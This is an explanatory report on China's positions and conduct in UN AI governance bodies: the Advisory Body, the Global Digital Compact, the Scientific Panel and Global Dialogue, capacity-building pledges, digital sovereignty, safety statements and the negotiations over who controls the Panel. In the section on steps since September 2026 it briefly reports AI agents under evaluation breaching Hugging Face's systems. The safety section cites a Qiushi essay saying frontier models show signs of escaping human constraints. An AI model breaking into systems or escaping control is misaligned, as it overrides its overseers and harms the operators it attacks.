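# China's positions in the UN's AI governance processes

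## The UN's AI bodies and how China takes part in them

Since 2023 the United Nations has built a civilian track for governing artificial intelligence (AI). It began with a temporary group of expert advisers and now consists mainly of a 40-person scientific panel and a yearly meeting of governments, companies, scientists and civil society. China has taken part throughout. It negotiates, votes and sponsors resolutions, and two of the panel's members are Chinese. In July 2026 it also founded its own organization in Shanghai, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Other forums, including the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, cover military uses of AI.

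### The Advisory Body and its seven recommendations

UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up the High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body) in October 2023. Its 39 members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and served in a personal capacity, not as delegates of their countries. Two were from China: Zeng Yi, who works on brain-inspired AI and AI ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law.

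Leila Minkara, of the UN Information Center in Washington, writes that the members spent nearly a year mapping the gaps in international discussion of AI, and concluded that the discussion lacked a scientific basis of agreed fact. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), made seven recommendations:

1. **Scientific panel:** independent experts would report every year on what AI can do, what risks it carries and what remains uncertain.
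2. **Policy dialogue:** governments and other stakeholders would meet twice a year, alongside existing UN meetings, to compare their approaches.
3. **Standards exchange:** standards bodies, companies and civil society would keep a common register of definitions and technical standards and look for gaps in it.
4. **Capacity development network:** linked training centres would offer expertise, computing power and data to officials, researchers and entrepreneurs.
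5. **Global fund for AI:** public and private donors would give money or computing power to countries that cannot pay for their own.
6. **Global AI data framework:** states would settle common principles for the origin, use and exchange of training data.
7. **AI office:** a small staff in the UN Secretariat, reporting to the Secretary-General, would support and coordinate the rest.

Within days of the report's release, states committed to versions of the panel and the dialogue. They reduced the proposed fund to a request that Guterres work out voluntary ways to finance capacity building, the UN's term for helping countries gain the skills, computing power, data and institutions they need to use and govern AI.

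### The Compact

States made those choices in the Global Digital Compact (the Compact), an annex to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. The General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, adopted both without a vote on 22 September 2024, and China joined the consensus.

The Compact commits China politically but not legally. It is not a treaty, so states do not ratify it and courts cannot enforce it. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly can mostly only make recommendations to its members. But the Assembly can also create UN bodies, write their mandates and appoint their members, so one paragraph of a non-binding text could have practical results.

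In paragraph 56 of the Global Digital Compact (GDC), states committed to establishing an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) "within the United Nations", with "balanced geographic representation". They also committed to starting a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) "involving Governments and all relevant stakeholders". Digital Watch quotes the paragraph in *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process on defining AI Scientific Panel*.

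The Panel writes a yearly review of existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, but does not prescribe policy. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of up to two days where governments and other stakeholders discuss cooperation on AI governance and hear the Panel's findings.

### From one paragraph to two working bodies

Agreeing how the two bodies would work took eleven months. The President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain to run the talks. The appointment was announced on 8 November 2024, according to their letter to member states (UN, 2024). These two "co-facilitators" consulted governments and outside stakeholders separately. They scheduled a meeting with stakeholders for 18 February 2025 and one with member states for the following day (UN, 2025).

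They issued an outline at the end of February, a first full draft on 19 March and four revisions between May and July, according to *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* by CADE, a civil society alliance that works on digital policy. On 26 August 2025 the Assembly adopted the result as resolution 79/325. The resolution gave the new bodies no budget line. The Secretary-General has to support them "within existing resources and mandates", and travel money for participants from developing countries depends on voluntary contributions.

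Three days later, the UN General Assembly's *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025) announced a launch meeting. The meeting took place in New York on 25 September 2025, during the week when heads of state and government gather there.

The Assembly appointed the Panel in February 2026, with China voting in favour and the United States against. Minkara gives the Panel's term as 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) identifies the two Chinese members as Song Haitao, dean of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, and Wang Jian, a cloud-computing specialist at the Chinese Academy of Engineering.

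The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had less than five months to prepare a report for the first Dialogue. Its *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, covers seven domains, including the science of AI, the economy, security, human rights and child safety. The Panel's central warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also described a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may get clear evidence too late.

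The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside the AI for Good summit of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* names the co-chairs as Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The co-chairs' summary, which came out only in September, lists recurring themes such as the "AI divide" between countries that can build and use advanced AI and those that cannot, human rights, and the protection of children. The summary is a record of the discussion, and states did not negotiate it line by line.

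### Steps since September 2026

On 21 September the Panel released its first thematic brief, on an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The experts said in the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that stopping this incident was no guarantee that humans can reliably control AI agents.

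Two days later France, then president of the Security Council, convened the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of the 194 statements in that month's General Debate mentioned AI, up from five statements four years earlier.

On 16 October the Assembly's president appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea to chair the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Unlike their predecessors, they must also hold talks among governments to "agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Those understandings will feed into the Assembly's high-level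 review of the Compact in September 2027, when states may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms.

That review may be contested, judging by a vote in late November. The Assembly's Second Committee, in which all member states deal with economic questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on the Panel and the Dialogue by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions, while *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, reports 42.

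Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, presented the draft as a way for governments to review the two bodies' first year. The text affirms a central coordinating role for the UN and stresses technology transfer and "digital sovereignty", roughly a state's right to make its own digital choices. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, called it an attempt to influence a separate UN digital process before substantive discussions had begun there. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue. The full Assembly was due to take up the draft in December. Neither EconoTimes nor РАПСИ reports how China voted.

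### How China acts at the UN

Two permanent missions carry out most of China's visible work in these bodies. The mission in New York negotiates texts, casts China's votes in the General Assembly, and speaks for China in the Security Council, where the country has a permanent seat and a veto. It also promotes China's own resolutions. In July 2024 the Assembly adopted one on closing the gap in access to AI, with US support, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support*. Like the Compact, the resolution is not binding.

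China's mission in Geneva deals with the UN agencies there, so its ambassador, Jia Guide, spoke for China in a session on AI divides at the first UN Global Dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026).

Both missions answer to the foreign ministry in Beijing, whose spokespeople also restate China's general position when events call it into question. In September 2026 a reporter asked whether a new bilateral AI dialogue with the United States meant China had changed its approach to global governance. According to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026), spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that China consistently wants the UN to be the "main channel".

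The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has a narrower role. It represents China in the ITU, and therefore in much of the UN's work on telecommunications and technical standards, but it does not run China's diplomacy in the General Assembly.

China also speaks through a bloc. Developing countries founded the Group of 77 in 1964 to negotiate together on economic questions. The group now lists 134 members, including China, but the Chinese foreign ministry says China is not a member and instead supports the group and cooperates with it under the joint name "Group of 77 and China". The country that chairs the group for the year reads out its common statements. When the Assembly adopted the resolution on the Panel and the Dialogue in August 2025, Iraq's delegate spoke for the Group of 77 and China on AI's potential to improve public services, education and health, according to the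 UN's meeting record.

### What counts as evidence of China's position

The strongest evidence of China's positions is what its government says in its own name, how it votes and which texts it sponsors. Even this evidence has limits, because a vote doesn't show the reasons behind it, and a consensus such as the one on the Compact can hide considerable private reluctance. News reports of speeches are less direct evidence than the speeches themselves. Xinhua, the state news agency, condensed Jia's Geneva remarks into two paragraphs with hardly a direct quotation, so its report is a good guide to the message but not to the exact wording.

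Statements by the Group of 77 and China are weaker evidence of China's position than its own statements. They show what China was willing to let the chair say on its behalf, which may be more or less than it would have said alone. A common statement also doesn't mean that the countries behind it will vote together. The Russian draft of November 2026 focused heavily on the group's traditional concerns, but only 79 countries in total voted for it, so at least 55 of the 134 countries on the group's list did not.

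Chinese scholars and commentary in state media rank last as evidence of the government's position. They can help explain the reasoning behind a policy, and sometimes they propose an idea before officials adopt it, but they do not commit the government. Neither do Song and Wang, who serve on the Panel as individual experts. When a state newspaper reports a ministry briefing, however, the ministry's statements are still official. This applies to Guo's answer on the "main channel", which Global Times printed.

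Much of the bargaining leaves no public trace. The co-facilitators' successive drafts show that wording changed between March and August 2025, but not which delegation asked for each change. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for the bloc of 134 developing countries, later described part of the argument over the Panel in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, in June 2026. By his account, the bloc wanted governments to have some link to the Panel and a larger say in nominating its experts, and countries of the Global North fiercely opposed any such channel. His account does not show how hard China itself pushed.

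## What China wants global AI rules to achieve: development, sovereignty and safety

China has published far more about what it wants AI rules to achieve than about how it negotiates them. It repeatedly states three aims: that poorer countries should gain the technology and skills to use AI (development), that each state should make its own digital rules and pick its own suppliers (sovereignty), and that AI should stay under human control (safety). Most of its UN work on AI since 2023 has gone into development.

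### The 2023 position paper and the Compact

*China's Positions on Global Digital Governance*, the longest early source, was published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in 2023, sixteen months before states adopted the Compact. The ministry never names the Compact in it, but very probably wrote it as China's input to the drafting. The first of its seven headings is "Connect all people to the Internet". Two other Chinese bodies sent the UN texts labelled as input to the Compact, and both texts open under almost the same heading. One came from CAICT, a state research institute for telecommunications, and the other from China IGF, which collected proposals from the Chinese internet community. All three texts seem to follow a common UN template.

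In the paper, the ministry calls access to digital technology an "inalienable legitimate right of all States", especially developing ones. It asks for finance, technology transfer, infrastructure and training for developing countries, and opposes "technological monopoly and unilateral coercive measures". China has its own interest in opposing such measures, because the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to it. Chinese texts rarely present this interest as separate from those of poorer countries.

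The ministry calls the right to development "the primary and basic human right". It writes that governments should respect their citizens' freedoms online but may regulate information to protect public order and national security. Its examples of illicit content include material that "incites subversion and secession". The ministry wants states to write common rules for the internet under the UN and to manage basic internet resources jointly. Companies, engineers and civil organizations can play a part "commensurate with their roles and responsibilities", but the ministry does not specify those roles and responsibilities.

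Much less is on record about the 2024 negotiations. Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* (2024) includes a machine-generated summary of a consultation on 29 February and warns that it may be inaccurate. According to the summary, China backed Uganda's statement for the Group of 77 and China, then spoke for itself about the 2.7 billion people without internet access and the help that developing countries need. It also offered its Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles from October 2023, as a model for international discussion.

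The summary records no comments from China on human rights or on who should govern the internet, although others raised both. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, rejected the idea of a trade-off between human rights and state sovereignty. Colombia defended the multistakeholder model, in which companies, engineers and civil society take part alongside states. A three-minute speech is limited evidence, so the 2023 paper is the better guide to China's views on both subjects.

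Compared with that paper, the Compact gave China much of what it wanted on development but little on internet governance. The first of the Compact's five objectives is to close digital divides, and states included the right to development among the human rights they would advance. But they also made international human rights law a foundation of the whole text, agreed that internet governance must remain multistakeholder, and promised to refrain from internet shutdowns. China accepted these terms when it joined the consensus.

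The foreign ministry welcomed the result the next day. Spokesperson Lin Jian claimed that China had taken part in the whole negotiation and played an important role in the Compact's adoption, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2024). Lin also praised the Compact's emphasis on development as a priority and on cultural diversity, according to the Chinese news portal NetEase. CGTN does not quote him on human rights, although the broadcaster describes the Compact as anchored in them.

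### Resolution 78/311 on capacity building

By then China had a General Assembly resolution on capacity-building, the part of the agenda it cared about most. The Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), without a vote on 1 July 2024. China's ambassador in New York, Fu Cong, introduced the text. It had more than 140 co-sponsors, according to Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024). Member states held four rounds of consultations on it, according to Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024).

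The resolution's central commitment is to narrow AI divides between and within countries, above all by raising the technological capabilities of developing countries, as JURIST's *UN General Assembly adopts draft resolution to bridge AI gap* (2024) explains. States also agreed that AI development should be human-centred. China Daily's *Resolution aims to bolster global efforts, advocates equitable access to benefits* (2024) quotes the resolution's call for "an open, fair and nondiscriminatory business environment". Chinese companies that lose access to foreign chips or markets can cite that wording, but it was general enough for the United States to support the text.

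The United States had led its own AI resolution, 78/265, in March 2024, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. The draft also covered capacity building, along with regulatory frameworks, human rights and data governance, according to the machine-generated summary in AGORA's database entry *UN General Assembly Resolution A/78/L.49* (2024).

The two resolutions overlap a good deal and differ mainly in emphasis. The American text deals with what kind of AI systems states should want and how to govern them, while the Chinese text, resolution 78/311, focuses on who gets to have such systems. Resolution 78/311 also refers to human rights, recalling the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in its opening lines.

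### Training programmes: pledges and delivery

In September 2024 China followed the resolution with its own programme, the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All. According to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, the plan contains five "visions" and ten "actions", which include connecting digital infrastructure, developing models and building datasets. The plan also set a target of ten training and seminar projects for developing countries by the end of 2025.

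China also proposed a Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, an informal group of UN members that it leads with Zambia. During the Assembly's session in September 2025, China added an "AI Plus" cooperation initiative, which People's Daily's *“人工智能应该是造福全人类的国际公共产品”* (2026) describes as a call for countries to apply AI across their industries in ways that suit their own conditions. China's domestic programme for spreading AI through its economy is also called "AI Plus".

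In *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, Fu (2026) named five fields for the initiative, including public well-being, industry and culture, but gave no budget or target for it. He was more specific about the Group of Friends, which in two years had held four open meetings and three workshops in China, with nearly 200 representatives of member states.

That total is hard to reconcile with earlier figures. In May 2025, Fu said two seminars, in Beijing and Shanghai, had drawn over 180 participants from more than 40 countries, according to China Daily (2025). China Daily also reported that 37 representatives from 35 developing countries attended a workshop at Tsinghua University in Beijing that month. If that workshop was not one of Fu's two seminars, total attendance had passed 200 before the next workshop, held in October according to *The 3rd Workshop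 on AI Capacity Building Held in Shanghai* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Fu may have counted different events, or only some of the participants.

It is also unclear whether China met its target of ten projects. It had held three workshops in the numbered series by the end of 2025, but other Chinese institutions also run courses, which may have made up the difference. In April 2026, for example, the science ministry ran a two-week programme in Shanghai. It had 21 participants from 12 developing countries, according to CGAIG (2026), an AI governance centre at Fudan University.

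Li Lecheng, China's minister of industry and information technology, led its delegation to the first Dialogue in July 2026. *China's Vision Shines in Global AI Governance* (Wang and Cui, 2026) reports that he offered to help other countries, especially in the Global South, develop AI technologies and services. *李乐成出席联合国首届人工智能治理全球对话* (China Electronics News, 2026) adds that he offered to cooperate on open-source innovation.

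Eleven days later in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars over five years, according to Xinhua's *China to provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries* (2026). He said China would also set up AI application centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and help 30 countries use MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system.

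The training pledge implies 1,000 places a year, roughly ten times the rate Fu reported for the Group of Friends. If every workshop were the size of the one at Tsinghua, China would need about 27 a year to meet it. The first took place at Peking University from 7 to 12 September 2026, and foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning presented it as the start of China's work to fulfil the pledge. Legal Daily's *外交部介绍中方举办新一期人工智能能力建设研讨班情况* (2026), which reports her remarks, gives no attendance figure.

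Developing countries have asked for more than courses. The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, called for "measurable, financed, and auditable outcomes" in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It wanted compulsory technology transfer and the global fund for AI that the Advisory Body recommended. Xi's pledges are measurable, but they consist of Chinese courses, centres and software, and China can decide much of what it provides and to whom. A global fund would let recipients spend the money outside China.

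A network of AI institutions from Africa, Asia, Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean launched in Geneva on 5 July 2026, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026). It offers a less China-centred channel for training. Shen Jian, a Chinese diplomat, welcomed it as a milestone.

Chinese development aid and Chinese technology exports are hard to tell apart. Wang and Cui cite Huawei's systems on South African railways, a mining platform in Thailand and a translation tool built on a DeepSeek model for earthquake relief in Myanmar as evidence that China is helping to close the AI divide. They also report that Chinese open-source models, which anyone can download, accounted for 17.1 percent of global downloads over the past year, more than any other country's. Such projects may well be useful to the recipient countries, but they also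 give China a commercial reason to defend other governments' freedom to buy from it.

### Digital sovereignty

In its 2023 paper, the foreign ministry used "cyber sovereignty" to mean a state's jurisdiction over the networks, data and online activity inside its borders, and its right to make its own internet laws. At the first Dialogue, Ambassador Jia Guide instead emphasised the choice of AI products, describing digital sovereignty as "the right to independently choose AI products without being coerced into taking sides" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”*, 2026).

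Sixteen days later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs developed the idea more fully in *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026). The ministry says countries should be free to choose their own AI development path, technologies, products and services. It also says they should keep supply chains open and avoid "over-securitization", its term for treating ordinary commerce as a security threat. It wants governments to lead, with other stakeholders taking part, and says private companies should not take over the state's role in governance.

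China submitted this paper to a new UN forum on state behaviour in cyberspace, according to USITO's *MOFA Released China’s Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance*. The most detailed version of the argument is therefore part of the UN's work on international security, outside the Dialogue.

Yang and Zhang (2026) report in China Daily that Lin Jian described digital sovereignty as a key principle put forward by China. Other countries also use the term, but not all of them mean what Jia means by it. In the 2024 Compact talks, Bangladesh wanted recognition of each nation's right to govern its digital domain according to its own values and priorities. The South Centre wants developing countries to control the data that companies use to train AI, and to avoid "lock-in to any single tech ecosystem".

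The South Centre's advice gives a government that already relies on Chinese equipment and models a reason to look for other suppliers or build its own. Jia's definition does not, because under it a country that freely buys everything from one foreign supplier is fully sovereign, even if it would later struggle to switch.

China's own trade policy has since tested this idea. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. They would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. According to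 ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

The draft fits the 2023 idea of sovereignty, because China is regulating technology under its own jurisdiction. It fits Jia's definition less well, because it restricts the kind of access that gives users more control. A foreign hospital could go on using a restricted Chinese model through an app, which leaves it more dependent on the supplier, but the draft's controls would apply if it wanted the model on its own computers. The open-source exemption makes this restriction considerably less severe, since anyone can download a published model and run it. Its future benefit depends on whether Chinese companies keep publishing their best models.

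China can argue that it never opposed all export controls, only those that use security as a pretext. The commerce ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that one purpose of the draft is to prevent misuse. The United States also cites security for its chip controls. Each exporter decides which of its own restrictions are reasonable, and countries that need the technology have little say.

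### Safety

Chinese officials use one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". A phrase like "safe and controllable AI" can therefore refer to AI systems escaping human control, cyberattacks, foreign interference or banned content, and listeners cannot always tell which. Human control is an old theme. In its 2023 paper, the foreign ministry wanted developers to ensure that AI is "always under the control of humans" and to avoid the premature use of technologies that could have serious consequences.

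At the first Dialogue, however, China's speakers said little about safety. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reports that Guterres named safety first among his four priorities. The Panel presented its warning about safeguards the same day. The published accounts of Li's and Jia's remarks do not mention dangerous capabilities or loss of control. Jia was speaking in a session on AI divides, which may explain the omission, but Li spoke at the opening and was free to raise almost any topic.

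This supports the view that safety is secondary for China, at least at the UN. Some Chinese scholars defend that order of priorities. *China's vision for global AI governance*, from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, argues that uses of AI in health, farming or education are "often more immediate" for many countries of the Global South than debates about governing the most advanced models. The argument has some force for a government without reliable electricity or trained staff. It is weaker for dangers that cross borders, such as an AI-run cyberattack, because a poor country may be less able to protect itself than a rich one.

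Safety also appears to be rising on China's agenda. In June 2026 Premier Li Qiang warned that the risks of "technological runaway" had become more pronounced and that the consequences could be severe if governance failed to keep pace, according to Xinhua's *(Summer Davos) China to continue to participate in global governance on AI* (2026). In July Xi called for AI to remain under human control at all times. *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reports that in the same part of the speech he urged countries to oppose stretching the concept of national security too far, a complaint about foreign restrictions.

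In its July position paper on cyber governance, the foreign ministry goes beyond general warnings and supports global standards and a system for testing large AI models and rating their risks. This is much closer to what safety researchers ask for than anything in the reports of Li's speech. But the ministry gives the idea only one sentence, and does not say who would run the tests or what should happen to a model that fails.

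In August the ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, Sun Xiaobo, spoke at a UN dialogue in Xi'an that the Deputy Secretary-General attended. He said some models are "reportedly capable of attacking critical infrastructure" and that without security "development is out of the question". *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo, Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence Affairs* (Sun, 2026) lists safety second among China's four proposals, after open innovation and before exchange among civilizations and global governance. Sun proposed no limit on dangerous capabilities and no duty to report incidents.

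These statements show that China's language on safety has become more urgent since the early summer of 2026, but its proposals have changed much less. The training places, the initiatives and the General Assembly resolution still focus on development.

The strongest warning came from outside the UN. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, published in November 2026 in the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, cited in LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. An essay in a party journal carries more weight than ordinary commentary, but it is not a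 government position. In Xi'an three months earlier, Sun had spoken of misuse and attacks on infrastructure but did not mention human survival.

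## Who should control the Panel and the Dialogue: governments or independent experts

States bargained hard in 2025 over who would choose and supervise the Panel's members, because a scientific panel can raise dangers that governments would rather not discuss. The Group of 77 and China, the developing countries' bloc that speaks jointly with China, wanted governments to oversee the Panel and negotiate the Dialogue's results. The European Union prioritized the Panel's scientific independence and a Dialogue open to companies, scientists and civil society, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

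### Political legitimacy and scientific independence

The bloc set out its design in a statement by Iraq's delegation on 14 March 2025 (Group of 77, 2025). To achieve "a balance between political legitimacy and scientific credibility", it proposed a plenary of government representatives, a bureau (a steering committee) elected by states, and working groups of independently selected scientists. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a similar structure, and the bloc cited the IPCC's scholarships as a model for training.

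The best argument for this design is that only governments can turn findings into law, and they are more likely to act on findings they helped to commission. Developing countries have a further reason to want it, because they host few of the leading AI laboratories and could get only a few seats if members were selected purely on scientific reputation.

Experts who are independent of governments may still depend on companies. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the Panel, made this point to the General Assembly in June 2026, according to the machine-generated transcript in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary*. She said the Panel faces pressure from governments and from a field that industry largely funds. She also said the Global South understands better than anyone what it means to depend on systems it did not build and cannot inspect.

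The argument for independence is that governments have a stake in what the Panel finds, because they build, buy and regulate AI. In Derechos Digitales' *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), seven civil society organizations objected to an early plan for an advisory committee elected by states, warning that it could "mediate or neutralise the substance of the Panel's outputs". Tech Policy Press' *UN launches AI panel and dialogue* adds that if appointments look political, the Panel could lose credibility before it publishes anything.

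Much of the disagreement is about whether governments are more likely to ignore findings they had no part in or to weaken findings they helped produce. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a proposal from Oxford, would pair a council of 40 states with a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts to guard against both.

### How each draft would have chosen the Panel

The first proposal from the co-facilitators, the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, was close to the independent model. In the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), dated 28 February, they proposed choosing experts on scientific merit, with a selection committee overseeing open nominations. Two weeks later, the bloc "strongly" rejected the committee.

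The co-facilitators' zero draft of 19 March divided the Panel into two committees, according to the paragraphs reproduced in the International Chamber of Commerce's response (ICC 2025). The Secretary-General would have appointed an Expert Committee of 20, and the General Assembly would have elected an Advisory Committee of 40, with equal numbers from each UN regional group. States would have chosen two-thirds of the members, but the 20 experts would have controlled all the reports. Member states reviewed this draft five times between 1 April and 12 May, according to the calendar in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*.

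The first revision, of 15 May, came closest to the bloc's design. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes a single Panel of 40 members and a separate appointment committee of 20. The Secretary-General would have picked half of the committee, and a new "Plenary on AI", a subsidiary body of the General Assembly, would have elected the other half from states' nominees. The Plenary would also have met twice a year to discuss the Panel's work and give input, but CADE does not list approving reports among the Plenary's powers.

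Three weeks later, on 4 June, the co-facilitators, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), sent out a second revision that dropped both the Plenary and the appointment committee and offered "bridging proposals" on the points of disagreement. Under this version of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), the Secretary-General would hold an open call and recommend a "closed list" of 40 people for the General Assembly to appoint. The Panel's annual report would be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

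Later drafts kept this method but changed the conditions. The third revision, of 24 June, no longer described the list as "closed". It limited each nationality to two members, barred UN employees and raised the maximum number of Panel briefings to the General Assembly from one to two a year. The fourth, of 17 July, dropped the reference to nominations by member states and replaced the nationality limit with one on institutional affiliation.

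Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández put that fourth revision under a silence procedure, which meant states would accept it unless one objected by 1 p.m. the next day. One very probably did, because an August letter from the UN General Assembly's president includes a fifth revision, dated 1 August, that the official calendar omits. The final text restored both state nominations and the limit on nationality. The bloc had wanted a larger part in nominations, so restoring state nominations suited it, but the drafts do not show who asked for either change.

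The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), resolution 79/325, passed without a vote on 26 August. Under it, the Secretary-General recommends as many candidates as there are seats on the Panel, so states can in effect accept or reject the list but not choose from it. The first call drew more than 2,600 candidates, who were reviewed by the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General*. The compromise therefore let UN officials make most of the choice, although neither side had asked for that.

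### When states excluded military AI

Accounts of the negotiation differ on when the draft excluded military AI. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* lists the exclusion among the additions of 24 June. But Global Partners Digital, a human rights organization, had already criticised it on 17 June in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), its critique of the second revision.

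The drafts support Digital Watch's account. In the second revision, the words "non-military domain" appear only in a description of the Compact. In the third, states applied the limit to the resolution itself, and in the fourth they extended it to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue. That wording is in the final text.

Global Partners Digital was nevertheless right to expect difficulties with "dual-use" systems, which have both civilian and military uses. In June 2026 Russia reminded the Panel to stay out of military matters. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel with Ressa, replied that the report did not cover military applications as such, but that AI-enabled cyberattacks also involve criminals and terrorists. The Panel can therefore study a capability's criminal uses but not its military ones.

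### What the bloc asked for and what it got

The table compares the bloc's requests of 14 March 2025 with resolution 79/325.

| Request | Final text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A plenary of government representatives within the Panel | No plenary; the co-chairs brief the General Assembly and hear its views up to twice a year | Lost |
| A bureau elected by states | The Panel elects its own two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs | Lost |
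| No selection committee | No committee; the Secretary-General recommends 40 names and the General Assembly appoints them | Won |
| A Dialogue with separate tracks for governments and for other stakeholders | One joint meeting with a high-level governmental segment; separate talks among governments before the 2027 review | Partly won |
| A free-standing Dialogue at a fixed place | A separate forum, but held beside other UN meetings and alternating between Geneva and New York | Partly won |
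| Policy outcomes, such as recommendations or shared governance frameworks | A co-chairs' summary each year; governments also seek "common understandings" before the 2027 review | Partly won |
| No high-level review of either body | The General Assembly may decide in the 2027 review whether their terms continue | Lost |
| Capacity building, including fellowships or training through the Panel | A Dialogue topic and a task for UN agencies; no fellowships and no dedicated money | Partly won |

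The bloc did not get most of the provisions that would have given governments a role in the Panel's daily work. Its one outright win in the table, the absence of a selection committee, matters less than it appears to. The bloc had called a committee unnecessary because it expected states to elect the bureau, but UN agencies screened the candidates instead. The bloc also won a smaller request, not listed in the table, that voluntary contributions to the two bodies be made public.

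China did better on the Dialogue, where the main question was whether governments would negotiate a result. The May draft provided for a declaration on AI governance, the 24 June draft for a separate resolution, and the July draft for a declaration again. The final text calls only for "common understandings" and does not specify their form, so governments could agree on something substantial in 2027 or on almost nothing.

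The Group of 77 (2025) said in its statement at the adoption that its flexibility did not mean it would compromise on its core priorities. It named capacity building first, then a say in nominations, a clear outcome for the Dialogue and "a strong intergovernmental framework". The bloc had opposed the 2027 review, but can now use it to reopen all four issues.

### Civil society's objection and the bloc's answer

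Global Partners Digital accepted the May draft's appointment committee as an improvement but saw the June draft as a step backwards. It wrote that a "purely state-led selection process undermines inclusive, transparent and balanced governance". It also objected that the draft confined outside stakeholders to a single plenary segment of the Dialogue. The organization reported that the bloc could not support the June draft either, because the bloc wanted member states to have the leading role and developing countries to get more help with their own AI laws and policies.

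The complaint about selection seems overstated, since the June draft already provided for an open call and for nominations from non-governmental sources. The complaint about the Dialogue is stronger, because governments will conduct the negotiations before the 2027 review and need only take other stakeholders' contributions "into account".

The bloc's published statements contain a reply to Global Partners Digital based on representation, though they do not name the organization. In March the bloc argued that governments should decide policy, with companies, academics and civil society advising them on technical and ethical questions. In August it called for the "full inclusion of developing countries" in shaping AI governance. Every state has a seat at the UN, whereas an open meeting can favour organizations that can afford to send people.

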